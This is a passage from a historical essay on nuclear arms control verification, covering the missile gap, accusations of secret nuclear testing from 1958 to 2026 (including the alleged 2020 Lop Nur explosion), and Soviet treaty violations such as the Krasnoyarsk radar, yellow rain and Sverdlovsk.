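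Kennedy probably gave these orders without knowing whether there was a gap. The former NSA analyst thinks someone could have told him around his inauguration that there was none. But Kent wrote in a February 1961 note that the agencies did not know how many missiles the Soviets had, and the June estimate shows that they still had not agreed. Polaris was a sensible answer to that uncertainty because a submarine at sea would survive a surprise attack whether the Soviet Union had 50 missiles or 500.

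The corrected estimate came on 21 September. That same month, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara proposed a 1963 budget that included 100 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 50 on mobile launchers and 96 more Polaris missiles. Minuteman was the Air Force's new ICBM, small enough to build in large numbers. The Air Force had asked for 600 Minutemen in silos, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff together for 300. The new estimate is not needed to explain why McNamara chose fewer, because the Army and Navy had already recommended no more than 100.

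Nobody on that list proposed stopping the buildup. The Polaris force grew to 41 submarines and 656 missiles, well above the number Kennedy had announced when the gap was still in question. In a later memorandum, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, the Pentagon kept Minuteman at the "previously approved level of 1,000 missiles". By comparison, the Soviet Union had 91 launchers in mid-1963.

Officials had reasons for a large force that did not depend on the missile gap. A Pentagon study of December 1960, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises, recommended a force that could do great damage in retaliation however a war began. The September estimate predicted that Soviet numbers would start to rise in late 1962 and described 100 or even 150 new launchers a year as feasible from about 1963. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara said that the main reason for the large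 force had been to insure against a possible Soviet build-up, and that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed so many weapons. This explanation supported the case he was then making against a new round of the arms race, but it does fit the estimates he had received.

Planners wanted to be able to hit Soviet military targets as well as cities. In a comparison published by the State Department, a force with 950 Minuteman missiles would kill about 80 million people in attacks on cities, and one with 1,200 about 83 million. The extra 250 missiles would have added little to deterrence, but they would have raised the share of the most urgent military targets destroyed from 60 to 75 per cent.

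None of this explains why the number was 1,000 rather than 800 or 1,200. Desmond Ball argued in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that it came largely from bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. That is a historian's reconstruction, but the services' requests varied widely, so it is plausible that the final figure was a compromise.

Belief in a gap was therefore probably one reason for the haste of 1957 to early 1961, and it certainly helped justify the spending. It seems to have affected the eventual size of the force much less. By the time officials learned there was no gap, the factories were running and the Air Force had plans for the missiles. The fear that the Soviets were ahead had also given way to a more lasting fear that they might catch up.

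### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

The public learned of the correction almost at once. On 25 September 1961 the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread the alarm, reported in *The Washington Post* that the maximum estimate of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to well under 50. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, made the correction more or less official when he told a meeting of businessmen in Virginia that the United States could absorb a Soviet surprise attack and strike back at least as hard. He also made clear that the government could penetrate Soviet secrecy and did not believe the Kremlin's boasts.

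The speech was meant to reassure America's allies and warn Khrushchev during the Berlin crisis. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, later argued in *To Move a Nation* (1967) that it must have alarmed the Soviet leaders, who had always known they were behind but now knew that the Americans knew it too and might act on it. They had some reason to worry. The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) reports that in July 1961 military and intelligence chiefs had presented Kennedy with an assessment of plans for a pre-emptive attack. It infers that some of these chiefs saw a coming period of outright American missile superiority. The plans do not show that Kennedy meant to attack, but Soviet leaders could hardly be sure that he wouldn't.

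In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba. The plan included about 40 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach much of the United States from there. The Soviet Union had only 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, so the deployment would have roughly doubled the number of its land-based missiles that could hit American territory. It was a quick and fairly cheap way to make up for the lack of missiles he had falsely claimed to have.

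Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and that the missiles would also have evened up the balance of power. The first reason is credible, because the United States had sponsored a landing by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro. The second supports the view that Soviet weakness mattered, but not that Gilpatric's speech did. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had and could see the Americans building hundreds, so he might have wanted missiles in Cuba even if Washington had kept quiet. The speech did stop him from using the bluff, but historians can only infer how much that counted in his decision.

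## Nuclear test bans and the charge of secret testing, 1958–2026

While American officials were overestimating the number of Soviet missiles, they were also trying to work out whether the Soviet Union was secretly testing nuclear weapons. The charge of secret testing has come up in nearly every attempt to limit nuclear tests since. In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a limit that the Soviets had probably kept to. Since 2019 it has accused Russia and China of setting off very small nuclear explosions, and in 2025 President Trump gave other countries' testing as his reason for ordering American tests.

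### The moratorium and the big hole

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958, just after they began to negotiate a ban in Geneva. The moratorium rested on voluntary promises, so resuming tests would not have violated a treaty. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides had concluded that about 170 control posts around the world could detect underground explosions down to about five kilotons (5,000 tonnes of TNT) and tell most of them from earthquakes. Within months, the American government announced that data from its latest tests suggested that this was too optimistic.

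Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then found a way to hide an explosion. He was an ally of Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a ban. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks its surroundings and sends out a strong seismic wave. If it explodes in the middle of a large enough cavity, the pressure has fallen by the time it reaches the walls, and the rock merely flexes and springs back. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300. The largest reduction on record is only a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and hard rock would allow only 20 to 40, according to a 2012 National Academies report that Liang (2026) cites in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

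Decoupling is also hard to carry out. The volume of the cavity has to grow in proportion to the yield, and the cheat has to dig it, dispose of the rock or brine and keep radioactive gas from leaking, all without attracting attention. Daley bases his warnings about AI agreements partly on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, *The Politics of Verification* (1999). He recounts that opponents of a ban could assume the geology and construction that best suited a cheat, while supporters could stress the difficulty of the digging and what a cheat would lose if discovered. Both sides were making technical claims, but instruments can only show how much risk remains, and governments still have to decide how much to accept.

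The physicist Hans Bethe supported a ban, but he had checked Latter's theory and had to present it to Soviet scientists in Geneva in late 1959. He wrote in 1960 that presenting it had embarrassed him because it implied that the Americans thought the Russians capable of cheating on a massive scale.

American scientists were also doing work that came close to nuclear testing. In 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out dozens of experiments in which a chain reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. President Eisenhower had approved them on the view that they were not nuclear tests, though a Soviet official who learned of them might well have disagreed.

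In the summer of 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky advised President Kennedy that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, but that there was no evidence it had. The panel saw no urgent need for American tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed and wanted to resume testing, but Kennedy waited. For nearly three years, many in Washington suspected secret Soviet tests, but the United States did not resume its own.

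At the end of August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. It set off more than fifty explosions in about two months, mostly in the atmosphere, where they were easy to detect. One of them, at about 50 megatons, is still the largest nuclear explosion ever. The Soviet announcement blamed Western threats over Berlin and the tests that France, an American ally, had begun in 1960. It did not justify the decision by claiming that the Americans were testing in secret. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July, and when the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians. The Soviet Union prepared these large tests in secret but carried them out openly, so the moratorium did not end with the small hidden explosions that American experts had worried about for two years.

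### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that a complete ban would need some inspections on Soviet soil, to investigate tremors that seismologists could not identify. Khrushchev offered three a year, while Washington wanted seven. The Americans had once asked for twenty, but had come down partly because better data showed that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than experts had assumed. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had told the Soviets that about three would be enough, but the Americans denied this. Khrushchev later complained that he had talked his colleagues into accepting three and then been made to look foolish.

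How much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered depends on how inspectors would have chosen their sites. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random but always recognised a test when they visited one. Three inspections would then have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors, which would have improved both figures, but they might also have missed a test at a site they visited. A government could defend either number of inspections, depending on how much risk it could bear and how much it feared that the inspectors would spy. Daley also argues that each number was a political judgement, not one supplied by a technical expert.

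The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise of five inspections might not have saved the ban. The treaty they and Britain signed in August 1963 forbade tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which states could monitor from outside. It left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

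### The 150-kiloton false alarm

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons from 1976. It did not come into force until 1990, but both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime.

Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant explosion from the magnitude of its seismic wave, using a formula of this kind:

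magnitude = a + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

The value of *a* depends on the rock. American analysts knew the yields of their own bombs in Nevada, so they could work out that *a* is about 4.1 there. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the wave. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, stands on old, cold rock that carries the wave well, and its value of *a* is about 4.45. A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk therefore has a magnitude of about 6.1. The Nevada formula would put its yield at 440 kilotons, nearly three times the limit.

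Analysts knew that the sites differed, but their correction for the difference was too small. With a correction of 0.2 instead of the full 0.35, for example, a legal 150-kiloton explosion would still have looked like one of about 240 kilotons. Even with the right formula, random error will also push some readings above the limit if a state often tests just under it.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, one of several charges it made about Soviet compliance in those years. Strictly, tests above the limit would have broken only a Soviet promise, not the treaty itself. Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden, two American seismologists, had argued since 1982 that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. In 1986 the CIA changed its method for estimating the size of the tests, which lowered its estimates by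 about a fifth, but the administration kept making the charge.

The treaty provided a way to settle the matter, but only after ratification. Each side would then have to describe the geology of its test sites and disclose the true yields of some explosions there, so that the other could correct its formula. Yet the treaty spent the Reagan years in the Senate "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", according to Arms Control Wonk's collection of articles *The return of nuclear testing?*. Suspicion of cheating thus delayed the exchange of data that could have resolved it.

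The two governments got around this problem in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an explosion on site in Nevada in August, and American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September. The Americans put a cable in a hole close to the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock. Seismologists could then check the formula for Kazakhstan against a direct measurement of a Soviet explosion, which confirmed that the same yield produced a larger seismic signal there than in Nevada.

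Once analysts used the right formula, the earlier Soviet tests looked consistent with the 150-kiloton limit, as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded that spring, though one explosion could not prove that every earlier test had been legal. The two governments agreed on stronger verification in 1990, and the Senate then approved the treaty 98 to 0.

The mistaken charge never led the United States to exceed the limit, but it did help keep the treaty out of force. The Reagan administration also had another reason to resist tighter limits. It believed the country needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and in 1982 it had declined to resume talks on a complete ban. For officials who held this view, the charge of Soviet cheating was a convenient justification, even if they sincerely believed it.

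### The Senate vote of 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. According to the treaty's monitoring body, the CTBTO (2026), nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it before it takes effect still have not, including the United States and China. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, but its signatories share a "zero-yield" understanding, according to an advisory group statement published by the CTBTO (2019). This understanding forbids any test with a self-sustaining, or supercritical, chain reaction, and allows experiments in which the reaction dies out.

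A false alarm over Russia preceded the Senate's debate. On 16 August 1997 seismic stations recorded a small tremor near the Russian test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, where American intelligence had seen activity. Officials suspected a test, and the story reached the newspapers. Further analysis placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site, and it was almost certainly an earthquake. Supporters of the treaty could point out that the network had located a very small event, and opponents could reply that the government had still taken months to decide what it was.

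On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed two thirds. Opponents argued that Russia or others could test at low yields undetected, and newspapers had just reported that the CIA could not reliably monitor such tests. Many of the same senators also doubted that American warheads would stay reliable without testing, which would have been reason enough to reject even a perfectly verifiable ban. Party politics contributed too, because the Republican leadership called the vote at short notice and turned down requests from both parties to postpone it. Verification was probably a real concern for some senators, but it is hard to show that it decided the result.

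### Charges against Russia and China, 2019–2025

The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. In May 2019 the head of its Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to zero yield. When questioned, he spoke only of Russia's capability, but in June the agency stated that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. The charge concerned supercritical experiments roughly like those Los Alamos carried out in 1960. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, notes that such experiments release energy and so would breach a zero-yield ban.

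The charge against China was vaguer at first. In August 2019 the State Department said that China had probably conducted weapon-related "tests or experiments" the year before, but did not call them a breach. Its 2020 report, which The Tribune quotes, mentioned explosive containment chambers, digging at China's Lop Nur test site, and signs that China might operate the site year-round. China might need all of these for legal experiments too. FAS's *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the report for offering little evidence and noted that the administration had itself hinted at resuming tests. In May 2020 *The Washington Post* had reported that officials were discussing a quick American test to press Russia and China into negotiations.

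In its April 2025 report, the State Department was still "concerned" about both countries. On 30 October Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". It was unclear what he meant. As Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, not the Department of War, and some people thought he meant missiles. Russia had announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo days earlier. On 2 November the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

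Three months later, on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese nuclear tests in breach of their moratoria. The American delegation's text, DiNanno (2026), *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, also contains his new charge that China had conducted nuclear explosions, prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and used decoupling to hide them. He dated one explosion to 22 June 2020.

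### The tremor of 22 June 2020

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, 720 kilometres away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The positions he gave are about 60 kilometres apart, though locations for such weak signals are rough. The network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that, and Floyd said nobody could assess their cause with confidence from the network's data alone.

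Liang reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a signal from the area. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull rock along their path, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move rock from side to side. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so this pattern can point to one, but earthquakes sometimes produce it too, especially in recordings from a single good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

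A rough calculation is consistent with the charge but does not prove it. If the formula for Kazakhstan held at Lop Nur, magnitude 2.75 would correspond to about 5 tonnes of TNT for an explosion packed tightly in rock. With decoupling by a factor of 20 to 40, the yield would be about 100 to 200 tonnes, which agrees with DiNanno's "hundreds of tons". But seismologists fitted the formula to explosions thousands of times larger, so the result could easily be several times too high or too low. The calculation also assumes that the event was an explosion in a cavity, which is the point in dispute. According to the National Academies report, tests of 100 tonnes or more could help a country improve its designs, while experiments that barely reach a chain reaction are much less useful.

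More work on the recordings may narrow this down. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) examines that day's data by cross-correlation, which looks for faint copies of the waves from known events. It gives three possibilities: the event was too weak for the monitoring network to detect, the data centre missed it, or it never happened. The method could help because China's 45 acknowledged tests left recordings to compare with. A 2020 report quoted by Liang suggests that such recordings might reveal new explosions of a few tonnes at known sites. As of the treaty's thirtieth anniversary in 2026, nobody had independently confirmed the American charges against either country, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*.

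Floyd conceded in a later speech, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), that his network cannot determine the origin of everything it records. The treaty's negotiators foresaw this and also provided for consultations and on-site inspections, but these become available only when the treaty enters into force. As with the 150-kiloton limit, the accuser has not ratified the treaty that provides the means of answering the charge. China has not ratified it either. Floyd added that governments could take voluntary steps in the meantime.

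### What the three governments have done since

China called the charge completely groundless, accused the United States of inventing pretexts to resume its own tests, and asked Washington to reaffirm the moratorium. In August 2026 Yeaw argued that suspected Chinese testing justified American preparations to resume explosive tests (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). His argument went well beyond what Wright had said in November 2025.

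The United States has also tried to get better at detecting small tests. On 30 September it set off chemical explosives underground for this purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of the muffled kind of test that the Americans suspect. A government that was worried and wanted to know more would do this, but better evidence would also help one that was building a case.

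A week later CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had held informal talks about visiting each other's nuclear sites. One source in CNN's account said that China had raised the idea first and that the United States was open to discussing test sites (Scripps News, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban in 2023 but says it will not test unless others do. In November 2026 its envoy Mikhail Ulyanov repeated that Russia would respond to an American test in proportion, as Comănescu (2026) reports in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*. Four days later the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), does not mention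 testing.

### What would show that the suspicion is a motive

American officials use the suspicion as a justification, as Yeaw has done, and it may also be a motive. The general suspicion dates from 2019 at the latest, so it came before Trump's order. But the public record does not show when officials concluded that the event of June 2020 was a nuclear test, or whether Trump had heard of it by October 2025. The annual compliance reports never listed the event, perhaps because officials were protecting their sources or reached their conclusion only later. The best evidence would be a dated intelligence assessment and the papers Trump saw before his order.

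American officials might have had enough reason to favor testing even without suspecting China of cheating. The 2020 discussions suggest that some officials valued a test as a bargaining tool. Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, writes that the end of American testing in 1992 froze the performance of American weapons. Someone who regards that as a serious loss has a reason to test whatever China is doing. However, the experts in Losey (2025), *Experts*, expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and catch up. A government that agreed with them would have a reason not to test, so if it tested anyway, suspicion of cheating could well be the motive.

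The size of the test that the United States prepares will also help show its motive. If officials want to match hidden Chinese explosions, they should need tests of a few hundred tonnes at most. Preparations for a test of many kilotons would suggest another motive. No evidence has become public that American officials disbelieve the charge, which China calls a pretext.

Visiting Lop Nur would be the most direct way to find out, if inspectors could do more than tour the site. The radioactive gases they usually look for would have decayed long ago, but a nuclear explosion in 2020 would have left caesium that will remain in the rock for decades. The two countries could also set off a chemical explosion of known size there to calibrate the seismic readings, as the Americans and Soviets did with nuclear explosions in 1988. If drilling in the right place found nothing and the American preparations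 then stopped, that would be strong evidence that the suspicion had been driving them. But it would be hard to know where to drill, because NORSAR could not locate the tremor precisely, and finding nothing in one hole would prove little about the rest of the site.

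## Soviet violations, real and alleged, and the end of SALT II and the INF Treaty

In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of many arms control violations, including nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Opponents of arms control used these charges to argue that treaties with the Soviet Union were not worth having. Some of the charges were true. But many of these opponents had rejected SALT II, the main treaty at issue, before they had much evidence of cheating, so it is hard to tell how much the violations mattered to them.

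### Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger

SALT II came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. In November 1974 President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on its framework (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*). Each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, and up to 1,320 of these could carry MIRVs (multiple warheads that can each hit a different target).

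Ford's board of outside intelligence advisers thought that the CIA had been underestimating Soviet weapons. In 1976 the CIA's new director, George Bush, agreed to let outsiders check the estimates. Two panels examined technical questions, and a third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, examined Soviet objectives. This third panel, which became known as Team B, concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It conceded that it had prepared its report "in some haste", in twelve weeks.

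In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that outside criticism was a legitimate idea and that some of Team B's criticisms were valid. It also found that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome of the panel on Soviet objectives. The committee did not judge whose estimates were right. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

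Some of Team B's reasoning resembled the Air Force's during the missile gap. Team B found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines without using sound. Its members found this hard to understand, given how much the Soviets had spent on the problem, and suggested that such a system might already be in use.

The Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for higher military spending, started work in November 1976. Pipes wrote its first major policy statement, according to Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, a hostile profile. The group led the opposition to SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979. Its main objections were that the treaty let the Soviet Union keep its largest missiles while the United States had nothing similar, and that parts of the treaty could not be verified. The objection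 about verification had some merit that year, because the United States had just lost its best posts for listening to Soviet missile tests in the Iranian revolution.

The critics expected the Soviet Union to cheat because of what they thought it wanted, so their argument did not depend on proof that it had broken an agreement.

### Epstein's argument from disinformation

Epstein (1982), a journalist who wrote often about spying, went further and argued in *Disinformation* that the Soviet Union could control what American intelligence saw. In his account, the deceiver needs a channel for feeding in false information, such as a double agent or a radio signal he knows the enemy intercepts. He also needs a mole on the other side to report how analysts interpret the information, so he can keep adjusting the story.

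Epstein's main example was the accuracy of Soviet missiles. In the 1960s the CIA judged it partly from telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its testers in flight. The most important readings came from accelerometers, which the missile uses to work out its position. Each missile carried three, so the testers could falsify the readings from one and still learn what they needed from the others. Meanwhile, a Soviet official whom the FBI called Fedora reported that Soviet guidance systems had problems, and another Soviet employee tried to buy an accelerometer from a surplus dealer in New Jersey. The CIA concluded that the missiles were inaccurate, but in the early 1970s photographs of the craters left by test warheads showed that the agency was wrong.

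Epstein overstated his case when he called disinformation "the only plausible explanation". He himself acknowledged that the intelligence agencies doubted it, and he cited the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who thought that CIA analysts had fitted ambiguous data to a theory they already held. Epstein also believed that a source the FBI called Tophat was a Soviet plant. Tophat was Dmitri Polyakov, the general who had passed American disinformation to Moscow. The Soviet Union executed him for treason in 1988, so he was very probably a genuine American spy. Epstein could not have known this in 1982, but his apparent mistake shows how easily someone who expects deception can take a good source for a false one.

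The example is also less relevant to treaties than Epstein thought. SALT II mostly limited launchers and did not limit accuracy, and hiding a missile silo from a satellite is much harder than falsifying a set of readings. Telemetry did matter for one important rule, which restricted new types of missile.

A larger problem is that if every reassuring report may have been planted, evidence can raise suspicion but never lower it. A government that reasons this way will eventually pass any threshold for leaving a treaty, however well the other side behaves. Leaving would not help it much, because it would still have to count the rival's missiles with the same satellites. Epstein stopped just short of this view. He concluded only that a country's own satellites and sensors might never be enough, and he wanted a central counterintelligence unit to compare evidence from all sources.

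### A treaty that neither side had ratified

SALT II never took effect. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the treaty. Ronald Reagan, who had been on the board of the Committee on the Present Danger, campaigned against the treaty and won the presidency in 1980.

Reagan kept to SALT II's limits anyway. In 1982 he promised not to undercut the treaty, or the expired 1972 agreement on offensive missiles, as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer*, sent to Reagan's national security adviser in 1986, explains that when the administration told the Soviet Union in 1981 that it did not intend to ratify SALT II, it ended its legal duty as a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

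What American officials called violations of SALT II were therefore broken political promises, as with the 150-kiloton limit. The most serious charges concerned the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Geneva Protocol, which did bind the Soviet Union in these years.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 an American satellite photographed an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards. A large radar in the interior could help to guide interceptors as well as give warning, so it might form part of the nationwide missile defence that the treaty banned.

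The radar's location and direction worried American officials because they suggested preparations for a nationwide defence, according to a 1985 press report, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. In the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), a visiting fellow had complained that the Reagan administration was "strangely silent" about the radar.

The Soviet reasons seem to have been much more mundane. According to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), Soviet radars could not detect missiles coming from the north-east, and in September 1979 the government approved a plan to close the gap. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had a brutal climate and no infrastructure for the work. Building on permafrost cost three times as much, according to Mind.ua's *Stopping Missiles in the Air*, and the Soviets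 had already learned how difficult it was at another Arctic radar. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon quotes two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who say that the defence minister and the General Staff made the decision and that cost was the deciding factor.

The planners knew about the treaty and hoped to get around it by calling the radar a space-tracking station, which the treaty allowed inland. Podvig thinks it would have tracked satellites too, but it was the same type as the early-warning radars the Soviets were building elsewhere.

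Savel'yev and Detinov had an interest in making the decision look innocent, but the gap in coverage supports their account, as does the subtitle of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986), which describes the radar as closing "the final gap in coverage". If they are right, this violation fits neither the frightened cooperator nor the opportunist very well. Nobody seems to have argued that the Americans were cheating, or that the radar would let the Soviet Union defend itself against them. On their account, the military wanted to save money and underestimated the political damage a convenient breach would do.

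Soviet officials kept denying the violation in public after admitting it among themselves. In a December 1986 note published by the National Security Archive, the Central Committee official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. The following November, six senior officials proposed offering to dismantle the equipment as a last resort, if the United States agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* also contains their counter-charge that the United States had installed a similar radar at Thule in Greenland and was building another at Fylingdales in England. The treaty barred new radars of this kind outside national territory. The Americans replied that they were modernising old radars, which was at least arguable.

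The United States demanded that the Soviet Union tear the radar down. In July 1988, soon after Reagan's advisers had recommended declaring the radar a material breach, a Soviet negotiator offered to dismantle it but still called it a space-tracking station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had violated the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). He said the leadership had taken some time to learn the whole truth. That is hard to accept entirely, since Katayev's note was almost three years old and Shevardnadze himself had signed the 1987 proposal. The Soviet Union demolished the radar, and in 1991 the two governments signed a treaty cutting long-range weapons.

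### Yellow rain and Sverdlovsk

On 13 September 1981, in West Berlin, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people bleed, vomit and die. An American laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons that certain fungi make, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The US government accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons to its allies and using them itself in Afghanistan, and put the deaths at more than 10,000. If the accusation was true, the Soviet Union had gravely breached the Biological Weapons Convention.

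Government laboratories in several countries then found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues noticed that the grains were hollow. Bees digest the inside of a pollen grain and excrete the shell, whereas pollen that people collect for sale keeps its contents. The grains also came from plants that bees visit in the region. In 1984 Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley went to Thailand, where a swarm of bees flying too high to see easily showered them with yellow droppings.

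American officials said the Soviets had added the pollen to carry the poison, perhaps because grains of that size stay in the body. They also pointed out, reasonably, that bee droppings do not kill people and that laboratories had found toxins in samples from some of the victims. But the British and American military laboratories tested dozens of samples without confirming the toxins. A team the American government had sent to Thailand found that many witnesses changed their accounts or had only heard about the attacks from others.

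The bee explanation is very probably right about the yellow spots, but it does not explain what made the refugees ill, and a few researchers still think some chemical attacks may have happened. Disease and ordinary weapons killed a great many people in the war the Hmong were fleeing, which could explain most of the deaths. The American government never withdrew the charge.

The other germ-weapons charge turned out to be correct. In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. In March 1980 the United States asked whether there had been an accident with a biological weapon. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, thought this explanation plausible. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the outbreak, admitted that military work had caused it.

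Meselson was then able to lead a team to the city, where they mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but pathologists had hidden tissue samples that pointed to anthrax in the lungs.

The government was wrong about yellow rain, and Meselson was wrong about Sverdlovsk for twelve years, so neither could be trusted every time. Physical evidence settled each case, but when the government made its charge, nobody had been able to collect that evidence or had thought to look for it.

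### From the noncompliance reports to May 1986

In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a report with seven findings of actual or probable Soviet noncompliance. They included yellow rain, the nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, and the radar, which the report called "almost certainly" a violation. The most important charges under SALT II concerned coded telemetry and a new missile, the SS-25. The treaty allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile, and the Soviets already had one. They said the SS-25 was only an improved version of an older missile, and the treaty permitted such improvements within narrow limits of size and weight. The coded telemetry made it difficult to check whether the SS-25 stayed within those limits.

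More reports followed. A Defense Department paper attached to Poindexter's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* quoted the December 1985 finding of "a pattern of Soviet non-compliance". Presenting the charges as a pattern made them more persuasive, but it also grouped a doubtful claim about fungal toxins with a radar that was clearly visible by satellite.

In June 1985 Reagan decided to keep observing the limits for the time being, subject to conditions (Reagan Library, 1985). He had a missile submarine dismantled to stay within them. The Soviet government accused him of gradually "crawling" out of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

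He had to decide again in spring 1986, when a new Trident submarine was about to begin sea trials. To stay within the limits, the navy would have to scrap two old Poseidon submarines. *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting*, a secret record from the Office of the Historian, shows what his advisers told each other in private that March.

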